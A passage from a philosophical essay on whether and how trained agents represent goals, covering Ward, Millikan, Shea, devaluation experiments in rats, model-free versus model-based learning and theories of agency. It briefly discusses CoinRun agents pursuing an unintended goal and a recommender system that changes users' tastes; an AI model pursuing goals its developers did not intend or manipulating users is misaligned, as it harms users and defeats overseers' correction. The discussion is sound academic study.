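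Ward concludes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means roughly that small changes to the state would produce small changes in the outcome. Throwing a ball depends on some states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced, but these states don't represent throwing a ball because they contribute in the same way to all sorts of actions. A state that has always produced a grasp through the same behaviour still meets the second condition if it would have produced one differently after the loss of a finger.

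The most serious objection is that this account still counts triggers as representations. A motoneuron meets its muscle at many junctions and could cause a contraction by releasing its chemical at different ones, and a heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If these count as different behaviours, the neuron and the heart represent something. Ward sketches two replies. The first is that what counts as a different behaviour may depend on what we want to explain, but then whether a state is a representation depends on that too. The second is that two behaviours may count as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently, but Ward concedes that this may be circular. Theories of perception have the same problem, since any two glimpses of a bagel differ slightly. The problem is less pressing in a maze, where taking different corridors is clearly different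 behaviour.

Another objection comes from work on signalling games, in which one player observes the world and sends a signal, and the other player acts on it. Following David Lewis, several philosophers treat the signal as a command if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and as a report if the receiver has to deliberate. This suggests that a *tighter* link to behaviour makes a state more directive. Ward replies that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. A heartbeat is very tightly linked to the movement of blood, but it isn't a representation of either kind.

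Ward also accepts that the criterion would disqualify many of the "motor commands" that neuroscientists describe, and sees this as a strength because scientists are often unsure when to call brain activity a representation. Shea (2018) had already argued against a similar requirement in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. If a command must be able to work through several behaviours, the command that moves a hand to a particular point may not count, and Shea thinks this leaves out an important part of the explanation of how people act. But the dispute is mostly about the commands that carry out a goal. Shea distinguishes a state with the content "get sugar" from one with the content "move the right hand to this point", and a state that leads to sugar by whatever movements are necessary would also meet Ward's criterion.

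### A rival criterion

In *Functions in Mind* (2001), the philosopher Carolyn Price also held that we should attribute a represented goal only if doing so helps to explain behaviour. For Price, the explanation must show why the behaviour was appropriate. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to shade their eyes, so we have to mention the goal on that occasion to make sense of the movement. The movement of the blood always serves the same function, so we can make sense of it without mentioning a goal.

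Ward objects that on this view a system's inner workings hardly matter. A bacterium whips its tail to escape danger, to find food and to move towards light. Because these functions differ, represented goals would control the tail however simple the bacterium was inside. Price's text can also be read as adding a requirement that different internal states cause the movement on the different occasions. Ward thinks this is too strict, and uses Price's own example of an animal whose navigation system only ever guides it back to its birthplace to mate. Price says that the animal doesn't need to represent a goal, because the function never changes. But suppose one state makes the animal swim when it is in water and fly when it is in the air, always towards its birthplace. Describing that state as representing the birthplace would help to explain how the animal gets there.

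Ward's argument is more convincing, and the disagreement matters for trained agents. Developers often train an agent on a single task, such as reaching one fixed exit, which puts it in the same position as the homing animal. On Price's view, such an agent couldn't represent its goal, no matter how flexibly it pursued that goal.

### Two maze agents

Two agents follow the same routes to the cheese. The *table agent* has a table that pairs each possible view of the maze with a move. At one junction, the view switches on an internal state whose only effect is to make the agent turn left. The *target agent* holds one internal state, G, throughout its run and combines it with whatever it has registered about the walls.

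If we block the left-hand corridor, the table agent still turns left, unless the blockage changes its view and the table has a suitable entry for the new view. The target agent turns right, although G hasn't changed. If we changed G instead, the target agent would head somewhere else, through whichever corridors were open. By Ward's criterion, the table agent's states are triggers and G is a directive representation.

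With a large enough table, the table agent would handle every blockage, and nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them. Internally, the table agent would still have a separate state for each response, while a single state would guide all the target agent's routes. Behaviour in altered mazes is therefore good evidence that an agent represents a goal, but not proof.

The whole table does not represent a goal, even if it is treated as a single state that leads to cheese through many different moves, because its contribution is not *specific*. Changing one entry changes one move in one situation, so no single entry can redirect the agent from the cheese to the exit. A network's parameters, which also stay fixed from maze to maze, do not represent a goal either, unless changing a few of them would give the agent a new destination and leave its other skills intact.

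The target agent may still not intend anything, because Ward's criterion applies equally to desires and intentions.

### What is the state about?

If the cheese was always on the same square in training, G might represent the cheese, the square, or anything yellow. On the most developed answers, what a state represents depends on its *function*, meaning what it is supposed to do, and that function comes from its history.

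Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, describes the proper function of a type of thing as, roughly, what it has been doing that accounts for its continued reproduction. A thing can have a function that it rarely performs successfully. For example, the eyeblink reflex usually goes off uselessly, but its function is still to keep things out of the eye. A representation is directive if it has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it represents. This explains how a desire can be about an outcome that never happens, since the desire can fail to perform its function.

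Fred Dretske started from natural signs, such as smoke, which carries information about fire. According to *Varieties of Meaning*, Metapsychology's review of Millikan's book of that name, Dretske proposed that a sign comes to represent something when it acquires the function of carrying information about it. Millikan objects that the mechanisms behind such signs do produce them when working normally, but that this isn't their function. Dretske's proposal is a better fit for a state that registers the cheese's location than for a state like G, whose function is to get the agent there.

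Shea gives the most useful version for trained systems, and illustrates it with a simple robot that moves along a line. A register r tracks the robot's position, another register holds a fixed value t, and the wheels respond to the difference:

movement depends on t − r

Suppose t is 10. At position 4 the difference is 6, so the robot moves forward. If somebody pushes it to 13, the difference is −3 and the robot moves back. It stops only at 10. So r describes the robot's position, while t directs the robot to its destination. t also passes Ward's test, because the same value leads to different movements from different starting points, and changing the value changes the destination.

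This explains how the robot reaches position 10, but not why stopping there is a success. Shea imagines that an earthquake in a workshop assembled such a robot by chance. If a random event then changed t to 7, we would have no reason to call this a fault rather than a new destination. But if the robot has kept running because it recharged at a power source at 10, going to 7 is a failure. Shea therefore requires an outcome that the system produces robustly, across a range of conditions, and that has helped to explain why the system behaves as it does. The explanation may involve natural selection, learning from feedback, or the survival of the individual organism. A designer's intentions can also supply a function, though the content then derives from the designer's mind.

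Reward training is a form of learning from feedback, so on Shea's theory a network can acquire functions during training and keep them afterwards. This is an advantage over Schroeder's theory of desire, which requires the agent's representations to drive learning. Shea developed his theory for simple systems and set aside human beliefs and desires, but this is not a serious limitation for agents in mazes.

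### Does the history matter?

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues against using a system's history to determine its functions when the system is a product that people use. If developers train a language model to predict text and then deploy it to answer factual questions, its *deployment function* on this account is to answer questions. The fuction of each internal component, on the same account, is whatever it does that contributes to that purpose.

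A component can have a deployment function even if nobody understands the component. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so the minerals' function was to form plates. Deployment functions allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, as historical functions do. They also fit the practice of researchers who look inside models, because these researchers usually want to know how a component helps or harms the task at hand, not what it was good for in training.

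A theory that takes its standard of success from the users' purposes works better for states that describe the world than for goals. If the users of a maze agent start using it for something else, its components may get new functions without any change in the network, and it would be odd if that gave the agent a new goal. Also, one reason to look for goals in a trained agent is to find out whether it has one that nobody wanted. The theory will tend to classify an unwanted goal as a malfunction, which may be true but doesn't tell us what the agent is trying to bring about.

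Another approach uses structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, says that a set of internal states corresponds structurally to part of the world if we can match states to things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where each *place cell* is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity preserves the layout of the rat's surroundings.

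Such correspondences are easy to find, because almost any structure corresponds to almost any other if we are free enough in how we match them. Williams therefore argues that a correspondence gives content to a state only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success at some task. Several models of route planning meet this condition, because in them a rat standing still activates sequences of place cells and picks the shortest one that ends at the food.

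Structure alone can't make a state a goal, because a map can show where the food is without directing anyone to go there. Shea suggests how a map might come to direct action. Suppose the cell for the next location became active as a target, and the rat moved so as to reduce the difference between that activity and the activity for its present location. The same cell would then mean "go there" when used as a target and "I am here" when used to mark the rat's present location. This is a supposition about rats, but researchers could look for the same mechanism in a maze agent. Because the cell's meaning depends on how it is used, structure doesn't replace function. Williams's condition refers to *success* at a task, so we still need a standard of success, and the obvious candidates are again history, design and use.

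### States that describe and direct

Millikan argues that some states both describe a situation and direct behavior. She calls them *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. For example, a hen that finds food makes a call that directs her chicks to come. The call also describes the situation, because it works properly only if there is food there. The chicks respond without first working out what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat. Millikan holds that such states are more primitive than beliefs and desires, because a pure description and a pure goal are useless unless combined with each other.

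If this is right, simple trained agents may have no separate goal to find. A state that registers "cheese to the left" and sends the agent left both describes where the cheese is and directs the agent towards it. But in the target agent, the state that directs the agent to the cheese is distinct from the states that track the walls, which is why the same goal can lead to different routes.

Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's theory of function implies that all representations both describe the world and direct action. Any representation must lead to some range of behaviours to be useful, so it seems to direct the agent to do something in that range. Shea replies that an instruction as vague as "do A or B or C or..." is unlikely to explain why the system does anything in particular. This seems right, but the reply relies on Shea's own theory,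 which ties content to what explains success. Millikan would have to add something similar to her theory to make the same reply.

Millikan suggests that human intentions are probably double in this way too. An intention directs what a person does, and it also describes their future so that they can plan around it. The brain already needs a representation of what the person is going to do in order to guide the action, so building a second one for planning would be wasteful. This argument doesn't show that brains work this way, but Shea describes a simpler case with the same structure. When someone raises an arm, the command that moves the arm also serves as a sign that the arm is about to be up, so muscles in the legs and trunk adjust before any feedback arrives. In a trained agent, a state that drove behaviour and also served as a forecast for the agent's other planning would come closer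 to an intention than G does.

### Cheese or something yellow?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. As part of this argument, they imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They think the mouse is still directed towards cheese, and conclude that an agent's internal states need not completely encode its goal, since the environment partly defines that goal.

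Most of the theories above accept that what an internal state represents depends partly on the environment. A frog can't distinguish flies from other small dark moving things, and snaps at them all. Shea argues that its state still represents something like a fly at a certain location, because earlier frogs survived by catching something nutritious, not just something small and dark. By the same reasoning, if cheese fed the mouse and yellowness merely accompanied the cheese, the mouse's state can be about cheese even though it detects only yellow. The example is therefore compatible with an internal state representing the goal, but it shows that we can't always identify the goal from that state alone, because two mice with identical brains and different histories could have different goals.

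Rajcic and Søgaard add the case of an astronaut who is heading for the Evening Star and learns from an astronomer that it is Venus. This case supports their argument less well than the cheese example, because the Evening Star is Venus and the astronaut's state already picks out the right object under another name, whereas many yellow things aren't cheese.

The CoinRun agents illustrate a problem with the reply from history. If we reason as Shea does about the frog, the state that makes them move right has the function of getting coins, since coins earned the reward, and an agent that runs past the coin is failing at its goal. Langosco and colleagues thought such an agent was pursuing a different goal. Shea does allow states to direct the means to an end, so perhaps the state's content is "go right" and getting coins was only the purpose it served. But it isn't clear from Shea's theory which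 description is correct.

A state's training history is relevant if we want to know whether the agent is doing what its training rewarded. To predict where the agent will go when the coin is somewhere else, we need to know which outcome the state brings about by varying the agent's behaviour, and that outcome is getting further to the right. Similarly, if the mouse is offered white cheese and a yellow block, it will presumably go to the block, whatever its state represents according to its history. The outcome a state controls is therefore the better guide to what an agent will try to bring about, and we can identify it by separating things that always occurred together in training.

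### Mice that track their progress

Rajcic and Søgaard's other challenge draws on an experiment with real mice. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained 13 mice to collect water from four locations in a three-by-three grid, visiting them in a fixed order, a, b, c, d, and then starting again at a. The locations changed from task to task, but the loop stayed the same. Experienced mice learned this structure so well that in a new task they often went straight from d to a on the first round, before they had made that journey.

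The team recorded from the medial frontal cortex of seven of the mice. About 74 per cent of the neurons responded to how far the mouse had got towards its next reward. One neuron might fire early in each journey and another just before the end, wherever the reward was and however long the journey took. A neuron that fired early would do so in the first 3 seconds of a 9-second journey and the first 5 seconds of a 15-second one. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the mice can reach a goal without representing it explicitly, because they can represent their progress through a task instead.

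A neuron that fires halfway through every journey can't guide the mouse to a particular location, because it fires the same way wherever the water is. Something else has to distinguish one destination from another, and El-Gaby and colleagues found candidates in the same recordings. Some neurons, which they call anchors, fired at a particular combination of place and progress, such as arriving at a reward in location 6. Others fired at a fixed distance from that point in the sequence, such as three rewards later, wherever the mouse then was. When the team worked out a neuron's anchor from some tasks and tested it on another, 39 per cent of the relevant neurons matched the prediction, against 25 per cent by chance. The pattern is therefore real, but it describes many individual neurons poorly.

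The activity of these neurons also predicted what the mouse would do. If a neuron was more active than usual at its own point in the sequence, the mouse was more likely to return to the anchor location up to tens of seconds later in the loop. This held across tasks in which the mouse took different steps before returning, and after the team controlled for the mouse's choices over the previous ten rounds. Activity at other points in the sequence did not predict a return.

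A state that precedes arrival at a particular place, whatever route the mouse takes, is roughly what we would look for under Ward's criterion. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an agent *can* reach a goal without representing it, as the table agent does, but these mice are a poor example. The recordings don't establish that the activity causes the return. El-Gaby and colleagues propose to test this by using light to switch on selected neurons at a chosen moment. If their account is correct, the mouse should head for the corresponding location tens of seconds after the light goes off.

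## Is acting on learned preferences the same as pursuing a goal?

An agent that can reach the cheese through any open corridor may still go there after the cheese has turned poisonous. Its behaviour then depends on where its moves lead but not on how much it values what it finds there, and goal-directed behaviour depends on both. Psychologists test the two separately in animals. They either make an outcome less valuable or stop an action from affecting whether the outcome occurs, and then see whether the animal changes its behaviour.

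### Rats, levers and pellets

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one of two foods, sugar pellets or grain pellets, and gave them the other free. Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe the procedure in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. After training, the experimenters took the lever away and made the rats ill when they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

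The rats that had lost their taste for the food they earned by pressing a lever pressed it less than the rats that had lost their taste for the free food. Both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to one of the foods, so illness alone can't explain the difference. In a later test, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so the rats could not learn on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. Since coming to dislike the pellets, they had never received them for pressing the lever. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned at different times: that pressing brings these pellets, and that these pellets are bad. Other researchers have since obtained the same result with monkeys and people.

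This procedure is called *outcome devaluation*. A related procedure, *contingency degradation*, breaks the link between action and food without changing the food's value. An animal first learns to press for a pellet, then the experimenter starts giving it pellets whether or not it presses. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of the brain research, defines goal-directed behaviour by its sensitivity to these two changes. *Controlling one's world* reports a version with marmosets, which learned two actions that each earned a different juice. On some days, the researchers also gave them one of the juices free. The marmosets worked less for a juice when they were getting it free, so a general loss of thirst doesn't explain the drop.

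### A criterion for intentional action

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed using such experiments to decide when an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate the criterion in reply to their critics Allen and Bekoff. It requires evidence that the action results from a desire for some outcome, combined rationally with a belief that the action causes that outcome. Devaluing the outcome alters the desire, and degrading the contingency between action and outcome should alter the belief.

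Heyes and Dickinson wanted a test for purpose that behaviour could fail, because people see purposes almost everywhere, even in sunflowers that turn to the light. One of their examples is a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and so pecked at it. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. It kept pecking but eventually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

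Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might reasonably believe that its action works some of the time. Chicks in a similar experiment still got food on about 30 per cent of trials while they kept approaching the bowl. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon got its food on the trials when it didn't peck. If it pecked because it believed that pecking brings food, those trials should have weakened the belief, but they revived the pecking. This reply is convincing, and it shows how a behaviour can look like an attempt to get food without being one.

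Negative results need to be interpreted more cautiously. In experiments by Dickinson and Dawson, rats learned to work for sugar water while hungry and were then made thirsty instead. Their behaviour changed only if they had previously had the sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would expect thirst to change any rat's desire for the sugar water, and would wrongly conclude from unchanged behaviour that the rats weren't acting on a desire at all.

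"Intentional" in this debate means resulting from a belief and a desire, much as in Davidson's early account. A rat that meets the criterion has shown that it presses the lever to get the pellets, but not that it decided to press beforehand or would stick to that plan if something slightly better turned up. The criterion is therefore a good test of goal-directed action but too weak for intention in Bratman's sense.

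### Stored values and predictions

Suppose two artificial agents are trained in a cage with a lever that yields food, worth 10, and a chain that yields sugar, worth 6. Both learn to press the lever. Then, while away from the lever, they discover that the food has become worthless.

The model-free agent stores a value for each action:

Q(lever) = 10, Q(chain) = 6

Neither number records what the action produces. The agent wasn't pressing the lever when it found out about the food, so the discovery changes neither number and the agent keeps pressing. If each fruitless press lowers the lever's stored value by 10%, the value falls from 10 to 6.6 after four presses and to 5.9 after the fifth, when the agent switches to the chain.

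The model-based agent stores what each action leads to separately from what each outcome is worth, and combines them when it has to choose:

value of action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × worth of outcome

The lever now comes out at 1 × 0 = 0 and the chain at 1 × 6 = 6, so the agent pulls the chain without pressing the lever even once.

Before the food changed, both agents ranked the lever above the chain and always acted on that ranking, so an observer would have credited them with the same preference. But only one pressed the lever because of the food. The other had a *habit*, which in psychology means a response that a familiar situation triggers, whatever the response now leads to. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, an online essay, quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook for the usual distinction that preceding stimuli control habits, while consequences control goal-directed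 behaviour.

Contingency degradation distinguishes the two agents less clearly. Suppose the food is worth 10 again but starts arriving free, and pressing the lever adds no more. Neither agent can respond until it has experienced the free food. But the model-based agent can learn by sitting still that food arrives anyway. If it assumes the food will keep coming when it pulls the chain, it can work out that pulling the chain will now get it both food and sugar, worth 16, whereas the model-free agent has to pull the chain to find out.

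An agent can also pass a devaluation test by habit. Suppose its inputs include a hunger signal, and in training it often encountered the lever when it was full. It could store a high value for pressing when hungry and a low one for pressing when full, and would then stop pressing after a meal without predicting anything about food. The test therefore needs a change in value that the agent has never encountered in combination with the action, which is why Adams and Dickinson used a newly acquired aversion. Heyes and Dickinson make the same point about evolution. It has fitted animals to their natural surroundings so well that their behaviour there looks rational whatever produces it, so experimenters have to test them elsewhere. Trained networks are similarly fitted to their training environment, so they also have to be tested outside it.

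Many trained agents are also hard to test because nothing in them can register a change in an outcome's value. The cheese agent's parameters stay fixed after training, and it has no hunger, taste or memory of past meals. Researchers could devalue the cheese only by training the agent further, which would change the policy they wanted to test. A language agent is easier to test because researchers can tell it that an outcome has become worthless.

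### How training produces habits

The same animal can press the same lever out of habit or to get food, depending on how it learned. The earliest devaluation experiments with rats all failed, which Perez and Dickinson attribute to the schedule of rewards. Those experiments used *interval* schedules, in which a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson used a *ratio* schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet.

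In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared rats trained on ratio and interval schedules. In one comparison they matched the probability that a press would produce a pellet, and in another they matched the rate at which pellets arrived. In both comparisons, devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained rats.

Dickinson's explanation is that rats learn what an action does from how closely the rate of pellets follows their rate of pressing. On a ratio schedule where one press in ten delivers a pellet, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets about two pellets a minute, and one that presses 40 times gets about four. On an interval schedule where a pellet becomes available about once a minute, both rats get about one, so they have little evidence that pressing matters. People who pressed a key in a fictional investment game also judged the key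 more effective under a ratio schedule than under an interval schedule.

These results complicate the match between goal-directed action and model-based learning. In the standard computational account, the value of an action depends on how likely it is to bring a reward, and the 1983 comparison held that likelihood constant. Interval schedules also don't always produce habits. When Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on interval schedules with two levers that delivered different foods, devaluing one food reduced pressing on its lever, even when that lever was the only one present in the test. Perez and Dickinson propose a model in which the effects of a goal-directed system and a habit system add up, so a rat's pressing can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. Longer training shifts the balance towards habit.

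Artificial networks don't learn as rats do, but the comparison suggests we shouldn't infer from an agent's rewards whether it acts out of habit or pursues a goal. One learner can form a habit and another a goal even when their training environments reward an action equally often.

### Which trained systems are agents?

Researchers call any system that learns from reward an "agent". *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that they already did so in 1995, before modern neural networks, so the word isn't evidence about how such networks think. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that the word is still correct for systems trained by reinforcement learning, but not for those trained by *supervised learning*, where the training program supplies the right output for every input.

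The argument starts from Dretske's theory of action. A bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in the state that goes with red pellets. On Dretske's theory, the pecking is an action because the bird learned to produce it in response to that state, and learned this partly because the state is correlated with red pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets the same conditions but doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Some pattern of activations in AlexNet goes with pictures of pandas, and training has connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation.

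What AlexNet lacks, in Butlin's view, is any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. Calling one picture a panda has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action usually does affect the next situation, and the reward may come much later. A common model-free method, Q-learning, handles the delay by correcting each stored value in proportion to an error:

error = R + γ × Q(best action in the next situation) − Q(action just taken)

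Here R is the immediate reward and γ, set to 0.9 in this example, is a discount for delay. Suppose an agent can eat a crumb worth 1 or open a gate, which gives no reward but leads to a lever worth 10. Once the agent has learned the lever's value, opening the gate produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the gate's stored value starts to rise. Before long the agent passes up the crumb and opens the gate because doing so leads to the lever. Butlin holds that this kind of learning makes a system an agent with goals.

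This account has some surprising consequences. The two-button agent does not count as an agent, because pressing a button never changes the situation it faces next. A network that has stopped learning still counts as an agent, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. But a second network trained by supervised learning to copy the first network's every move does not count, even though the two behave identically.

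Butlin also denies agency to language models trained only to predict the next word. In use, each word they produce becomes part of their next input, but they never learned to exploit this. Training on human preferences could make them agents, apparently depending on the method. When a reward model scores whole answers that the language model has written, early words affect later inputs and the score covers the entire sequence, which seems to meet Butlin's conditions. Direct preference optimisation uses a fixed set of answers, so the model's outputs have no effect on its inputs during training. Two chatbots could therefore give the same answers, yet only one would be an agent. That may be acceptable if the question is what standards a system's behaviour is subject to, but the distinction is of little help in predicting what either chatbot will do.

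Butlin distinguishes this sense of "goal" from the one used to contrast goal-directed action with habit. The model-free agent at the lever has a goal in this weaker sense, because training gives us a standard for judging its presses, but it still fails the devaluation test.

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners in general have minimal agency, but that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can also act for reasons. This distinction is closer to the one the test draws. The model-based agent at the lever represents the facts that pressing brings food and that food is worth 10. Both facts favour pressing, and the agent presses because of them, whereas the model-free agent has only the conclusion in favour of pressing.

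Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this is goal-directed control under another name, and that philosophers usually require more of a reason. The brain calculates the results of possible movements to guide a hand, but the person can't reflect on these calculations or become aware of them, so it would be odd to call them the person's reasons. This is a good objection to treating *every* calculation about outcomes as a reason. It is weaker against the agent at the lever, because there the calculation determines what the whole agent does and not merely how a limb carries out a decision.

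### Can a model-free agent have intent?

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that intent doesn't require planning. They compare model-free agents to "System 1", Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking, though they warn that psychologists dispute the division of the mind into two systems. People do many things without deliberating, and we still consider those actions intentional. Similarly, in law, a killer who lost control under provocation may be less guilty but is still guilty.

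In their main argument, Ashton and Franklin apply a definition of intention from R. A. Duff's work on criminal liability. Under this definition, someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent rewarded for X can be said to want X. If the action became more probable during training because it led to X, this history might stand in for the belief. They concede that this may stretch "belief" too far, since the agent can't predict what its action will do.

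The devaluation test suggests that describing a model-free agent as wanting food stretches the idea of desire too far. After the food has become worthless, the agent presses the lever exactly as before, so a current desire for food can't explain the pressing. The reward function doesn't supply the desire either, because the trained policy need not represent that function.

Ashton and Franklin also consider another of Duff's tests, by which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. An agent with a value function might register such a failure as a kind of disappointment. When pressing the lever no longer brings reward, the model-free agent computes an error of −10, whether the food fails to arrive or arrives but is worthless. The error measures how much reward is missing but doesn't identify food as the agent's goal.

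The comparison with human habits is more persuasive at first, but habits show only that intentional action doesn't need deliberation at the moment of acting, not that it needs no intention at all. A commuter who drives to work without thinking about the turns is driving there intentionally. But the commuter decided at some point to drive to work, and will take another road on hearing that the usual one is closed. The philosopher Markus Schlosser, on whom Ashton and Franklin rely, holds that a habitual action is intentional only if the person has had a relevant conscious intention at some time. A model-free agent may never have had an intention.

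Ashton and Franklin suggest that model-free agents may count as intentional only when considered together with their training environment. This might be enough for a court. If a system trained to keep people watching videos could succeed only by changing their tastes, a court might reasonably treat the change as intended, because it was a necessary means to what the system was trained to achieve. But the connection between action and outcome is then found only in the record of the training, and the agent cannot use it when circumstances change.

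### Agency by degrees

Much of this disagreement is about where to draw a line, and Dung proposes not drawing a single one. A system has a profile on five dimensions, and it can be high on some and low on others:

| Dimension | A low level | A high level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Keeps seeking or maintaining certain states | Chooses by predicting outcomes and weighing their value |
| Autonomy | Starts acting without a prompt | Relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge |
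| Efficacy | Acts in a virtual world, or with human supervision | Changes the physical world without help |
| Planning | Has learned that some actions pay off later | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | (no separate low level) | Has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

On this view, the model-free agent at the lever has a goal in a minimal sense, because describing it as seeking food helps us predict what it will do in ordinary conditions. The model-based agent is goal-directed to a higher degree. Neither counts as having any intentionality, which Dung ties to acting for reasons. Dung presents reflection, together with beliefs that are separate enough from desires to combine with different ones and that change in response to new evidence, as sufficient for intentional agency. Dung leaves open whether a simpler system could qualify some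 other way.

A profile describes a whole system, not just its network. Dung rates language models low on autonomy and efficacy because they wait for a prompt and produce only text. If a developer puts the same network in a program that gives it tools and repeated turns to act, both ratings rise even though no parameter has changed. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also treat agency as several capacities that come in degrees, and separate having goals from forming expectations about which behaviour will serve them. They would call even a robot vacuum cleaner an agent if it maps the room and responds to dust, as long as we remember how limited it is.

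Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree fits the evidence from rats, whose lever pressing can be a mixture of habit and goal-directed action. But "the agent is somewhat goal-directed" is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent usually gets to the food, or that it will stop seeking the food when it goes bad. Only the second meaning helps predict how the agent will respond to a change it hasn't encountered before.

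### Must a capable agent contain a model?

"Model-free" describes how an agent learns, but the resulting network may still make predictions. A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* objects that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which learned complex video games by model-free methods, seem quite goal-directed. The Sokoban network mentioned earlier also plans, although nobody gave it a model. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents of a certain class must learn a predictive model of their environment.

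Their theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where any state can be reached from any other. The agent can see which state it is in and has at least two actions. It takes goals as input, including sequences such as "reach A, then B" and choices between such sequences. For every goal up to a certain length, it must succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can set its goals can then estimate from its choices alone, within a known margin of error, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. In that sense the agent contains a model of its environment, however it was trained.

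The proof works by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose the lever delivers food 70 per cent of the time, and the agent will press it ten times. It can aim for "food at most k times" or "food more than k times", and its first move shows which it has chosen. When k is 6, the chance of getting food at most six times is about 35 per cent, so a good agent aims for more than six. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so it aims for at most seven. This switch implies a probability of about 0.7. The estimate would be more precise with more presses and less precise if the agent made more mistakes. So longer goals and better performance both require a more accurate model.

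The result depends on the agent succeeding at varied goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that handles only immediate goals needn't contain such a model, since it can choose the best action without encoding how likely that action is to work. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents like the cheese agent, which takes no goals as input and has learned to do one thing.

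The theorem also does not establish that an agent chooses *by* consulting its model. The earlier table agent would satisfy the theorem's conditions if its table had an entry for every goal and every situation. An observer could recover the probabilities from those entries, but nothing in the agent would use them to choose.

The goals in the theorem also come from outside the agent. This is realistic because, as Chai and Railton observe, people still set most of AI agents' goals, as when a passenger gives a driverless car its destination. But an agent could predict its environment perfectly and pursue any goal it was given without having any preference of its own between food and sugar. Its model would include the probability that the lever brings food, but no reason to value food.

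## Are goals in the agent or in the observer's description?

We can predict what a thermostat will do in three ways. We can work through the physics of its parts. We can assume that it works as designed and turns the heating on below a set temperature. Or we can treat it as wanting the room to be at 70 degrees and believing it is at 60. Dennett called the third way the *intentional stance*. We assume that the system is more or less rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's account, a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way has beliefs and goals, so it could have a goal without containing any single state that meets Ward's criterion for representing one.

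Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that predictability alone isn't enough. A stone is perfectly predictable, but we gain nothing by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. Dennett's view is a form of *interpretationism*. Lederman and Mahowald define this as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that this requires neither consciousness nor intelligence, so very simple creatures might qualify.

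Readers of Dennett disagree about how real goals are on his account. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) take him to hold roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. A commenter on the online essay *The intentional stance LLMs edition* says that Dennett criticised behaviourism and thinks that goals do exist. Both can be partly right if a goal is a pattern in a system's behaviour, which exists whether or not anybody notices it but needn't correspond to any one part of the system.

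### Same behaviour, different insides

Realists about goals require more than a pattern in the agent's behavior. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a forum post from 2021, calls an agent *mechanistically* goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. It gives the example of two agents that both get out of a maze, one by following good rules of thumb and the other by searching through the possible paths. If they behave alike, the intentional stance applies equally well to both, though only the second contains a search for the exit.

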